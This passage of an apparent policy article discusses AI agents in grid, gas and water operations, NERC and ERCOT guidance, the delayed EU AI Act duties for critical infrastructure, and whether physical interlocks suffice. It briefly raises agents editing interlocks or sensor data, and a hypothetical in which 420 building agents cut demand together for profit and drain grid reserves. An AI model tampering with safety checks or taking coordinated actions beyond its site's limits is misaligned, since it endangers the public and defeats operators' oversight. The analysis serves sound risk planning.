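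The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes binding reliability standards for the continent's grid, has published a non-binding white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The American Public Power Association's summary of the paper describes a rush of new products and an increasingly complex power system. Texas RE (2026), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, presents AI as a support for human decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the state's grid operator, ERCOT, similarly describes machine learning that gives operators information and recommendations to act on during critical moments.

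### The EU AI Act after its delay

The European Union's AI Act creates binding duties, but they don't yet apply to infrastructure. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage the risks the systems pose, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

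Those duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing them took effect on July 27. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

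The term "safety component" may exclude many of the systems described here. An agent that watches for dangerous pressure in a gas network would probably count. One that only lowers a pumping station's electricity bill might not, even if it wears out the pumps or moves demand to a bad hour for the grid. Regulators and courts will have to decide which systems count.

### Are existing interlocks enough?

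Interlocks and safety-instrumented systems respond to physical readings, so they cut off the heat equally quickly whether a language model or a tired operator has opened a valve too far. On this view, owners can let agents try new ideas without understanding every decision, because the equipment blocks the dangerous ones.

The argument is convincing for fires, explosions and overheated machines, as long as the agent can't edit the interlocks or the sensor data behind them. It is weaker for slow damage such as wear or polluted groundwater, which may never trip an interlock. It also covers only one site at a time. Suppose agents at 420 large Australian buildings each cut demand by 500 kW in the same five minutes because a shared record shows that doing so earned money before. Each building stays within its limits and no interlock trips, but the combined cuts leave the grid with a surplus of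 210 MW, which would use up all the reserve that the market operator usually keeps for lowering output.

Defenders of interlocks can point out that the grid has its own protections. Frequency reserves work regardless of what caused a surplus, and a random delay could spread the change over several minutes. But grid operators size their reserves based on how often plants and customers have acted together in the past. Agents that share a model or learn from the same record could make that history a poor guide. To plan for this, an operator would need to know which sites the agents control.
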